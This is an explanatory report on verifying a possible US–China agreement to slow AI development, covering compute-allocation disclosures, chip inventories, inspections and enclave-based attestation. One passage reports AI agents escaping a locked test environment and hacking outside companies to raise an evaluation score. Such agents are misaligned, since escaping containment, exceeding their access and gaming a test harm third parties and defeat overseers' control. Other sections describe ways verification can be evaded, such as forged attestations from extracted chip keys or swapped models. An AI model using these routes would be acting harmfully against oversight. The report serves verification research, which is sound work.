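# Short AI timelines and the choice of research on verifying AI agreements

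## What an AI agreement would need to check, and how soon

Verification means checking that a party to an agreement follows its rules, without relying on that party's word. Arms control has depended on it for decades, but ideas for verifying agreements on how states and companies build and run powerful AI systems are newer. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement that limits AI development. Researchers are preparing to check one anyway, because some methods take years to build and a political opening for a deal may last only months. Satellites and inspectors are available today, but chips that disable themselves if tampered with, and mathematical proofs that a company trained a model as promised, need much more work. Which of these methods researchers should focus on depends heavily on when governments will want an agreement.

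### Why rivals would check each other

Companies and states both fear losing ground if they slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported experts' view that no single company can credibly slow down, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The belief that a pause would hand China the lead similarly deters Washington. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, discussing a pause that the US developer Anthropic had floated, noted that laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, subject to effective verification, and that both the United States and China would have to take part.

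Suppose the two states agree that neither will train a more capable model for a year. A state that complies gives up a year of progress, while one that cheats gains a lead that may grow, since better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. If neither state can check on the other, even a modest suspicion that the other is cheating can be reason enough to cheat. Verification raises the chance of catching a violation early enough to respond. It also lets an honest state show that it is complying, which it cannot do through assurances alone.

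The verifier is the party that checks the other side's computing, and the prover is the party being checked. In a two-state agreement each state is both, which complicates the engineering. As prover, a state wants to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its training data and its customers' requests. As verifier, it has little reason to trust a measuring device that the other side built, while the other side will suspect that a foreign device in its data centers is being used to spy. The engineering firm Amodo, which builds verification hardware, favors what it calls structured transparency, in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check and keep everything else private.

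### Three claims a verifier might test

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives typical examples of such claims. One is that a given set of chips runs only inference, which uses a finished model to answer requests, and does no training, which creates or improves a model. Limiting chips to inference would let people keep using existing AI while the development of stronger systems slowed or stopped. But the same chips do both jobs, and a building full of them looks much the same from outside either way, so the verifier needs some sign of what is happening inside.

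A verifier would also need to check that the model running on certain chips is the one that passed agreed tests. This matters most inside AI companies, where models now help to develop their successors. A company could submit a weaker model for testing and then run a stronger one. To rule that out, the verifier has to confirm that the running program uses the model file that testers examined, ideally without seeing the file itself.

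The hardest of Amodo's example claims to verify is that a training run follows agreed code and data. If a verifier could check this, a treaty could permit some training, for instance below a certain size or without certain techniques. But the verifier would have to establish what happened over weeks or months of computation, whereas the other two claims concern what the chips are doing at a given time.

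All of this applies only to chips that the verifier knows about. Unmonitored compute means AI chips outside the verification system, whether a state has hidden them or the system has missed them. Even a perfect check on every declared data center is worth little if the forbidden training happens in an undeclared one. Any serious agreement therefore also needs a reasonably complete count of chips.

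### Which methods are close to use

Two terms help in sorting the methods. Lead time is the time from the decision to build a method until it works at the scale an agreement needs. A near-ready method could be in use within about two years, from existing parts and institutions. Four families qualify, at least on paper:

- In declarations, each state lists its data centers and chips and describes what they do.
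- Intelligence agencies look for what the declarations leave out, using satellite images, electricity consumption, trade records and whistleblowers.
- Inspectors visit data centers and AI companies, look at the equipment and records, and question staff.
- Confidential computing, a feature of some chips already on the market, runs a program in isolation and signs a statement of what the chip ran; that signed statement is an attestation.

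A long-horizon method still needs a research advance or a new generation of chips. There are two main families:

- A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation was done as claimed, which reveals nothing else about it.
- Tamper-proof hardware resists interference or disables itself when someone interferes; the weaker, tamper-evident kind only shows afterwards that someone did.

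Retrofits blur this division. A retrofit is monitoring equipment added to an existing data center without changing its chips. It might include a power meter or a network tap, which copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable. It might also supply the records for recomputation, in which the verifier reruns a sample of past work to check whether it gives the reported output. Retrofits are less ready than their many ordinary parts suggest. Amodo's own pilot covers a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and the startup Lucid Computing is still instrumenting racks in a research cluster so that a government-funded team can try to defeat the monitoring. Nobody has measured how long it would take to get from there to a large commercial site with equipment both governments trust. It could take under two years with enough money and political pressure, or much longer.

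### Two dates that people confuse

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, which here means being able to replace top human researchers or experts. A governance window is a period in which governments are willing to conclude a serious agreement on AI. A forecast that AI will become dangerous in 2028 does not imply that verification must be ready by 2028, because verification methods have to be ready while a governance window is open. If a method takes five years to develop and the only window closes in three, work that starts now will miss it, whatever AI can do by then. The AI timeline still matters as a deadline, because an agreement that governments sign after they have lost control of the technology will not help them much.

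An opportunity for an agreement could come before AI is very dangerous, because a frightening incident can convince governments of the risk as a forecast might. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. One congressman's statement is far from a treaty, but only two weeks later Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, cited such escapes in a statement (2026) that called for mandatory rules and backed an international effort to manage the pace of AI.

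There are at least as many reasons to expect the window to open late. A government that believes it is ahead has little wish to stop, and one that is catching up may prefer to wait until it draws level. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, described China as closing the gap and building a rival governance body while American lab employees asked for help with pacing AI development. The window may also never open. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argued that China benefits from treaties that other countries enforce as law while it shields its own market and companies. Readers who accept this account could conclude either that a deal is pointless or that it is worth having only with strong verification.

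There can also be more than one opportunity to reach an agreement. Governments might sign a narrow deal after one incident, let it weaken as attention fades, and negotiate again after the next incident. American and Soviet negotiators agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear tests in 1963, but a treaty to ban the rest came only in 1996. A verification method that isn't ready for the first AI agreement could still be used in a later one, or added to the first one later.

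### How far apart the forecasts are

The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

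Lifland and colleagues' largest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%. Several simpler extrapolations, such as one from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Much of this evidence comes from one company and relies on staff estimates of their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues say their modeling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

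The same group has changed its dates before. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A median date is one the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too early or too late.) Forecasters will revise such dates many times, in either direction, during a five-year research program.

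Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is far more skeptical. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Erdil's disagreement with Kokotajlo is about whether AI can improve itself very quickly through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Even Erdil's estimate is high enough to concern anyone planning verification.

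These forecasts also concern different events. An AI that can replace one company's researchers might appear years before full automation, so part of the gap between 2027 and 2040 is a matter of definition. An agreement on AI development would probably have to come before the earlier event, so 2040 is a poor estimate of the deadline, even for someone who shares Erdil's view.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

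On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They did not ask for a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for one, on the ground that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the text and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies. By September people in the industry were debating the slowdown itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a passage that Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that international coordination had to become a top priority for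 governments. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

Governments have moved more slowly. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue in November, but *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) found no commitment in it to slow development. In Shenzhen on November 19, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and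 Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December, they have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have not agreed to any limits on development that could be verified.

### The two arguments

The argument for working on near-ready methods is that an agreement may be needed soon. If AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, an agreement in 2030 may come too late to matter, and a method that needs five more years of research can't help with an agreement in 2028. Better declarations, intelligence, inspections and attestation could decide whether a deal is possible when governments are ready to negotiate, because they can only agree to terms that their inspectors can check. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes furthest, arguing that human auditors throughout each AI company could already enforce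 detailed limits on development. If that is right, politics is the main obstacle, and the useful preparation is to train auditors and settle their rights of access.

The case for long-horizon methods rests on how little anyone knows about the window and how long an agreement has to hold. Governments may act late, or more than once. Five years of research can't be rushed, so a funder who postpones it will go without the results for at least that long. Short timelines don't remove the need for these methods. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project itself wants a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. In ten years a determined state can learn exactly what the auditors check and what they miss, while each hidden chip becomes able to do more. On this view, auditors and attestation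 might be enough to get a treaty signed in 2028, but the parties would need proofs or tamper-proof chips to keep trusting it in the 2030s.

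## Declarations, intelligence and inspections

If the United States and China signed an agreement in January 2027, they would have to check it with the tools that exist now, which are declarations, intelligence and inspectors. They could check that data centers had shut down, count most of the world's AI chips, and police rough limits on how much computing goes into AI research. They could not confirm what data a company had trained a model on, or that the model in use was the one that had passed its tests.

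### What a party would declare

A declaration begins with an inventory, which lists the number and type of AI chips at each data center and who owns and rents them. Inspectors can then visit a site, count the chips, and compare the count with the inventory. But an inventory can't show what the chips are doing, so a second part of the declaration has to report what their computing time is used for.

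The AI Futures Project published a design for that second part in November 2026. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute, or chip time, among AI research, safety research and customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out the procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The design is for companies, and a single government could impose it domestically, but a declaration between states would need much the same contents.

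Each company keeps a database that accounts for every chip-hour it uses (one chip running for one hour). Every job's entry lists the type of chip and the time window, and the rest depends on the kind of work. For a research job, the company records the owner, the code, the datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it records the account that made the request, the model, the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and whether the output later feeds into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to retain data. Programs that monitor for misuse have their own entries, which point to the work they monitor. Auditors need the links from research jobs to trace unexplained experiments back to a person, because AI agents now launch much of the research.

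The company then converts its chip-hours into one unit, since old and new chips do very different amounts of computing in an hour. Dean and Larsen suggest the H100-equivalent, which measures each chip against Nvidia's H100. Suppose a company logs 10,000 hours on H100s, all for customers, and 10,000 hours on a newer chip that counts as three H100s, all for research. Research accounts for half of the raw hours but 30,000 of the 40,000 H100-equivalent hours, or 75%. A company could change its reported shares considerably by choosing convenient weights, so Dean and Larsen want it to publish the conversion ratios.

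Next, people and AI classifiers sort the entries. The category that matters most is capabilities compute, which covers any work that makes AI more capable, even if the same work also helps safety. It includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and the internal inference that supports either. The company also estimates how much of its hardware sat idle, for example as spares or as new racks not yet in service. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities:

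| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They doubt that a year is enough and would use it to set up a more durable regime.

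Finally, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work, drawn in proportion to the compute they use. The sampling rule makes large projects hard to leave out. A project that takes up 10% of the non-capabilities compute has about a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws, while one that takes up 1% has about a 26% chance. But the sample is useful only if the descriptions are accurate, so someone still has to check them.

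Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false reports carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires, and move to financial filings or direct regulation as soon as possible. They hope that chief executives and boards who face liability will check their own numbers carefully. One company, Anthropic, has begun publishing voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

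### Why the basic version would not hold up in a slowdown

Dean and Larsen do not think their own baseline of logs, a published report and an outside audit is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company gains little by distorting a report that is only informative. But under a slowdown, when the report is used to enforce a cap on research, a company can gain on its rivals with every research chip-hour it reports as something else.

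Lifland says auditors have to confirm both that the compute they can see follows the claimed split and that there is no compute they can't see. Either check can fail without anyone telling an outright lie. A company may do capabilities work on chips that its own log doesn't cover, or staff may convince themselves that a borderline project counts as safety work. Dean and Larsen list both as particular worries, alongside deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

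The proposal's designers estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at around 6% even if companies were trying hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error is small compared with the example company's 66% but large compared with a 15% cap, because a company that reports 15% could really be spending 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows. An agreement that aims to cut research compute by two-thirds could tolerate that error, but one that sets a precise limit could not. This is also the designers' own estimate, for a proposal less than three weeks old. A trial in which a hired team tries to fool the auditors would be much better evidence.

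The definition of "capabilities" is a further source of error that better auditing can't remove. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say the simplest and most robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They reject it because companies should be able to spend their remaining compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information more widely. Their own definition is narrower but leans toward counting doubtful cases, because wrongly counting harmless work does less damage than missing work that speeds up AI. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That makes auditing practical, but a good idea tested on a handful of chips won't show up in the shares.

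Lifland argues against an agreement that forbids only very large training runs, which are conspicuous, and leaves everyday research alone. Researchers would keep improving their algorithms during the ban, and the first large run after it would benefit from all those improvements at once. Unused improvements could also leak to rivals in the meantime. To slow AI durably, an agreement therefore also has to cover ordinary research computing, which is spread over thousands of jobs and is harder to police.

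### Looking for chips that nobody declared

An auditor can check only what the company put in its log. To test whether a declaration is complete, the verifier needs evidence from elsewhere, and the best place to start is chip production, because few companies design AI chips and even fewer manufacture them. AI Frontiers proposes that the leading producers hand over detailed production and sales records, which the verifier would compare with the chips each side has declared.

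Outsiders can already do a rough version of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has sold by taking the AI chip revenue the company reports each quarter, estimating how it breaks down by chip model, and dividing by estimated prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025. A government with the chip makers' ledgers would need far fewer estimates.

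Counting chips is much easier than finding them. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its public dataset of chip clusters covered 10–20% of the world's total by computing power. It covered about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China and less than 4% of Google's own AI chips. Intelligence agencies surely know more, but these figures suggest that public information alone is far from enough.

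Trade records fill some of the gap. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an analysis for the US nonprofit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and corporate filings to trace Nvidia chips that US export rules bar from China. It identified three routes by which the chips probably reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also mapped the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny. The buyers left records even though they had strong reasons to be discreet. But estimating the total number of chips from routes like these takes a good deal of extrapolation.

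Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese customers use over the internet, so a declaration would have to list rented computing abroad as well as chips at home.

Large sites are difficult to hide because they use so much electricity. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Power use also gives a rough check on what a state has declared. If a state reports 20,000 chips at a site, and each accounts for 1.5 kilowatts including cooling and networking, the site should draw about 30 megawatts at full load. If the grid operator's figures show 60, inspectors would have reason to visit. Satellite images can reveal the construction, cooling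 equipment and power lines even when the grid operator won't cooperate. Neither power data nor satellite images show what the chips are computing, and both become less useful as sites get smaller or as newer chips do more work for the same power.

Personal computers and phones probably don't need to be in the inventory yet. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used specialized AI chips. It also cites an AI Futures Project estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret.

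People are the other source of evidence. A hidden project needs engineers, who talk, change jobs and sometimes have second thoughts. Whistleblower programs have exposed misconduct in other sensitive industries, and an agreement can add prearranged interviews with insiders, so that meeting an inspector doesn't by itself draw suspicion. An employee of a commercial AI company in California risks their career by speaking up, while someone on a secret state project, in either country, may risk prison, so whistleblowers are likely to be scarcest on the secret projects where the verifier most needs them.

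### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, some of whose writing is in the plan. Most of those chips sit in data centers too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. Each side would have to assume that the other was using the unmonitored 1.5% to cheat.

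Alexander gives the 1.5% without a range, but Epoch AI's smuggling figures give a rough idea of how uncertain it might be. If every Blackwell chip counts as three H100s, which is generous, the shipments that Nvidia reported through October 2025 come to about 13 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips would then be about 5% of that, or 2% to 12% across Epoch AI's interval. This doesn't refute the 1.5%, because other companies also make AI chips, so the share of the world's total is lower. By 2029 the world will also have many more chips, and those smuggled before 2026 will matter less. China would have reasons to declare most of them, because it could then run them openly. But the US would not know how many there were, so it could not tell a complete Chinese list from one that was a few percent short.

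Whether a hidden 1.5% is tolerable depends on how fast a covert project could use it. Alexander reports the group's calculation that a project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, because it would have so much less computing power than the open projects. A project with three times as many chips would presumably get there sooner. The margin also shrinks over time, so a chip count accurate enough in 2029 may not be accurate enough in 2039. Alexander notes that chips and algorithms improve every year, and once a dangerous system can be trained on a university laboratory's equipment, nobody could verify a deal against a party determined to cheat.

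### Inspectors in place of better chips

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart wrote one of the early surveys of this field in 2024 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that warns that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper compares two ways to keep track of chips. In the high-tech method, each chip regularly exchanges signals with several servers, and the delays show roughly where on Earth it is, so nobody has to visit. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and current chips can't stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and faking the location. In the low-tech method, inspectors go to the data center, count the chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. This needs no new technology, and MIRI thinks it could begin almost immediately.

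The same tradeoff applies to most of what a verifier would want to know. If the hardware can't yet provide trustworthy evidence about itself, inspectors can check it in person, provided that the other state lets them in. This requires an agreement with more intrusive terms, which is harder to negotiate and exposes more secrets. MIRI mentions the START nuclear treaty as a possible model for arranging the visits. AI Frontiers notes that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, so rivals do sometimes accept such terms.

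AI Frontiers would take the idea much further for AI companies. Inspectors would get read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and would work alongside employees in offices and data centers. Many companies already collect this material for their own purposes, including screen and keystroke records. AI agents could search it for possible violations, and inspectors would follow up in person. Unlike the compute shares, this access would let inspectors examine the content of the research, such as which skills a company's training data is meant to improve.

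An obvious objection to inspections is that each state would open its leading companies to its main rival. AI Frontiers replies that the companies' secrets are leaking anyway, since employees change jobs, publish their work and can be bribed or hacked. That is probably true of many research ideas, but the argument is less persuasive for finished models, customer data and military work, which governments do try to protect. An inspector who may read every file would also learn far more than a spy who steals some of them.

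The comparison with nuclear arms also makes the method look better than it is. Nuclear inspectors mostly have to count warheads, whereas an inspector in an AI company has to judge whether a given job makes AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield, in an article on that boundary, consider it too fuzzy for a perfect rule. The volume of logs is also daunting. If AI agents read them, each state has to trust the agents, and will be reluctant to rely on ones supplied by the other side.

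MIRI does not claim that visits will always be enough. Its summary notes that indirect signs of forbidden training, such as power draw, are hard to rely on when a party is trying to deceive. Better algorithms and training spread over many smaller sites will make detection harder. MIRI wants research on secure chips to go ahead alongside the visits.

### What the parties could agree to now

A halt is the easiest rule to check with these tools, because an idle data center draws little power and inspectors can see that its machines are off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the data centers to reopen. Shutting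 them down would be expensive, because they also serve customers. Governments might accept this after a catastrophe, but it is hard to imagine them accepting it merely as a precaution.

States could also limit where chips are and how many each side holds, except for chips that go unmonitored. They could introduce these measures in stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, includes a staged version that builds up slowly from the present situation, and its appendices discuss ways to locate existing chips. Starting with an inventory makes sense, because every later rule depends on it and mistakes in it take time to find.

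Coarse limits on compute shares come next. With strong auditing, a verifier could probably tell a company that devotes two-thirds of its compute to capabilities from one that devotes a fifth, but could not reliably tell 15% from 18%. Conditional rules are more demanding. For example, IFP, a US think tank, proposes moving resources away from risky automated research only once that research crosses a set threshold. The parties would have to agree on how to measure the risk as well as the compute, and the science of measuring what AI systems can do is still immature.

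Rules about research that needs few chips are harder still to verify, because such research leaves little trace in compute records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, lists 28 candidate mechanisms for such rules, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence work. It leaves open which research an agreement would prohibit. Some of the mechanisms are not ready to use, and others may prove undesirable. Search warrants, for example, do little good if a country's courts will not issue them against a project that its government wants to hide.

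Declarations, intelligence and inspections are weakest on claims about a particular model. A log might show that a company trained a model on a certain dataset, and inspectors could read the dataset, but they would still be relying on the company's records for the claim that the training run used this dataset and nothing else. They would have the same problem with the model that answers customers, or the one that the company uses for its own research. The company types the model's name into the log, so a stronger model could run under that name. Inspectors with access to a whole company could make such a substitution risky, since more people would have to keep quiet about it. To rule it out, they would need a record that the company's staff can't edit, and the most obvious source is the chip that ran the model.

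## Confidential computing on chips already in use

Some AI chips can already produce such a record. Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell chips. The feature serves a commercial need. For example, a hospital that rents a cloud computer wants to keep patient data from the cloud company's staff. The hospital's program runs in an enclave, a sealed-off part of the machine that the operator can't look into, and the hospital can use the attestation to check which software is running there. A verifier could use attestations in the same way to learn which model a data center is running.

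The AI chip can only do this with a server processor that has a matching feature, which Intel sells as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. Evidence about a single AI server therefore usually depends on two manufacturers.

### From the factory to the signed statement

The manufacturer burns a unique secret number into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps that follow for enclaves in general, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs Nvidia's version as far as its closed design allows.

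1. In secure boot, a small security processor inside the AI chip checks Nvidia's digital signature on each piece of firmware before running it. This protects the chip's owner, and anyone who rents the chip, against altered firmware. A distant verifier can't watch it happen and needs the later steps.
2. In measurement, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different one. The hashes tell the verifier what loaded, provided the verifier knows which software produces which hash. Trask and colleagues therefore want enclave software that anyone can rebuild from public source code to get the same hash.
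3. Isolation keeps the operator out while the program runs. The server processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key. The AI chip has to compute on unencrypted data, so Nvidia puts a firewall around that part of its memory and encrypts the traffic between the two chips. This assures the model's owner that the operator can't copy the weights, and assures a tester that nobody else can read the test questions.
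4. In attestation, the chip signs the list of hashes with its private key. The verifier first sends a random number, which the signed statement has to include, so that the prover can't pass off an old statement as a new one.
5. The verifier checks the statement against the manufacturer's key. For an Nvidia chip, the checking software follows a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's own root certificate, asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with Nvidia's list of approved values. If everything matches, a verifier on another continent knows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running firmware that Nvidia approved.

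Nvidia's statement covers only the AI chip's firmware and settings. The hashes of the operating system and the AI software come from the server processor, and software inside the enclave computes the hash of the model. The result is meaningless unless all of these are right. Trask and colleagues claim that the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to fake a result, not that enclaves remove the need for trust.

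### One model, from its test to its users

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that would catch a company swapping models after a test. The auditor loads its test questions and code into an enclave, and the company loads its model weights. The procedure keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the company. Software in the enclave hashes the weights, runs the test, and publishes an attestation that ties the hash to the score. Later, a server that answers customers loads the model into its own enclave and computes the hash again. If the hashes match, the server goes into service and can attach to each answer a signed statement that links the answer to the tested weights. If they differ, the server stops.

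Comparing hashes is the strongest part of the procedure, because nobody knows a practical way to give two different models the same modern hash. But any further training changes the hash, so a company that updates its model every week would need a new test every week, or a rule about which changes don't matter. Compression also changes the hash. The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues could only fit a compressed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, so their design includes an extra enclave that certifies which full model a compressed copy came from. Somebody still has to judge whether the copy behaves enough like the original. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with about 200 on a graphics chip, so it shows only that the procedure works.

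One weaker link is the software between the hash and the user. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited a service that runs AI on WhatsApp messages inside enclaves. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), lists 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded some settings after the measurement, so an insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have changed the system's behavior without changing the hash. Audits can find mistakes like this, and engineers can fix them.

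Incomplete coverage is harder to fix, because a server that runs no enclave sends no attestation. A company could attest to the approved model on nine-tenths of its servers and run something else on the rest. But inspectors with a good chip inventory would at least notice that some chips had sent no attestation.

The signing key is the most vulnerable part of this scheme when the prover is a state, because the state has the chip in its own building. If it can extract the key, it can sign any hash it likes. The forged statement would pass every check in the list above, so the prover would appear to be complying, and the verifier would have less reason to investigate than if the statement were missing.

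### Slowdown

Older measurements suggested that confidential computing caused a fairly large slowdown. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, compared one H100 with and without protection. The unprotected chip produced 17.7% more text per second with a small model and 21.1% more with a larger one. They advise operators to keep 15–25% extra capacity in reserve.

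*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found much smaller performance losses on the newer B200, about 1–3% for inference with well-configured software. Badly configured software lost 30–40%, so tuning may explain as much of the gap between the two papers as the chips do. The calculations themselves ran at almost full speed. Most of the delay came from encrypted communication, both between the server processor and the AI chips and among the AI chips themselves. Training involves a lot of communication among chips, and it ran 10–13% slower on eight of them. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they ran each comparison on the same machine and changed only the protection.

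For a government that wants an agreement, even the worst of these figures is a small loss compared with switching data centers off. But the figures come from single machines, and a large training run depends on traffic between thousands of them.

### Two pilots

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic tried out an enclave together, using software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for working on data without sharing it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Each side first published a mock version of its material so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real version. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code,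 an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it, and only the researcher who had proposed the test received the results.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Computation and file transfers took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though the test had only five rows and neither side had anything to lose. Participants said the process exposed them to too much technical detail and asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible to the tester, which a company with a secret model would not accept.

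OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot missed the central goal, because neither side was protecting anything confidential. A second pilot, which Google announced in August 2026, came closer. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran secret prompts against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, on a single H100. No model had ever processed AVERI's prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that before this pilot, either the testers had to hand over their prompts or the company had to hand over its weights.

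*Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, acknowledges how much the evaluation still depended on trust. Any code Google kept secret was supposed to call only approved functions, none of which could send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Gemini's software to fit this rule was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, even though AVERI was hiding its prompts from Google. These gaps may be acceptable for a benchmark, since Google has a reputation to protect and little to gain from reading the questions, but two rival governments would not accept them.

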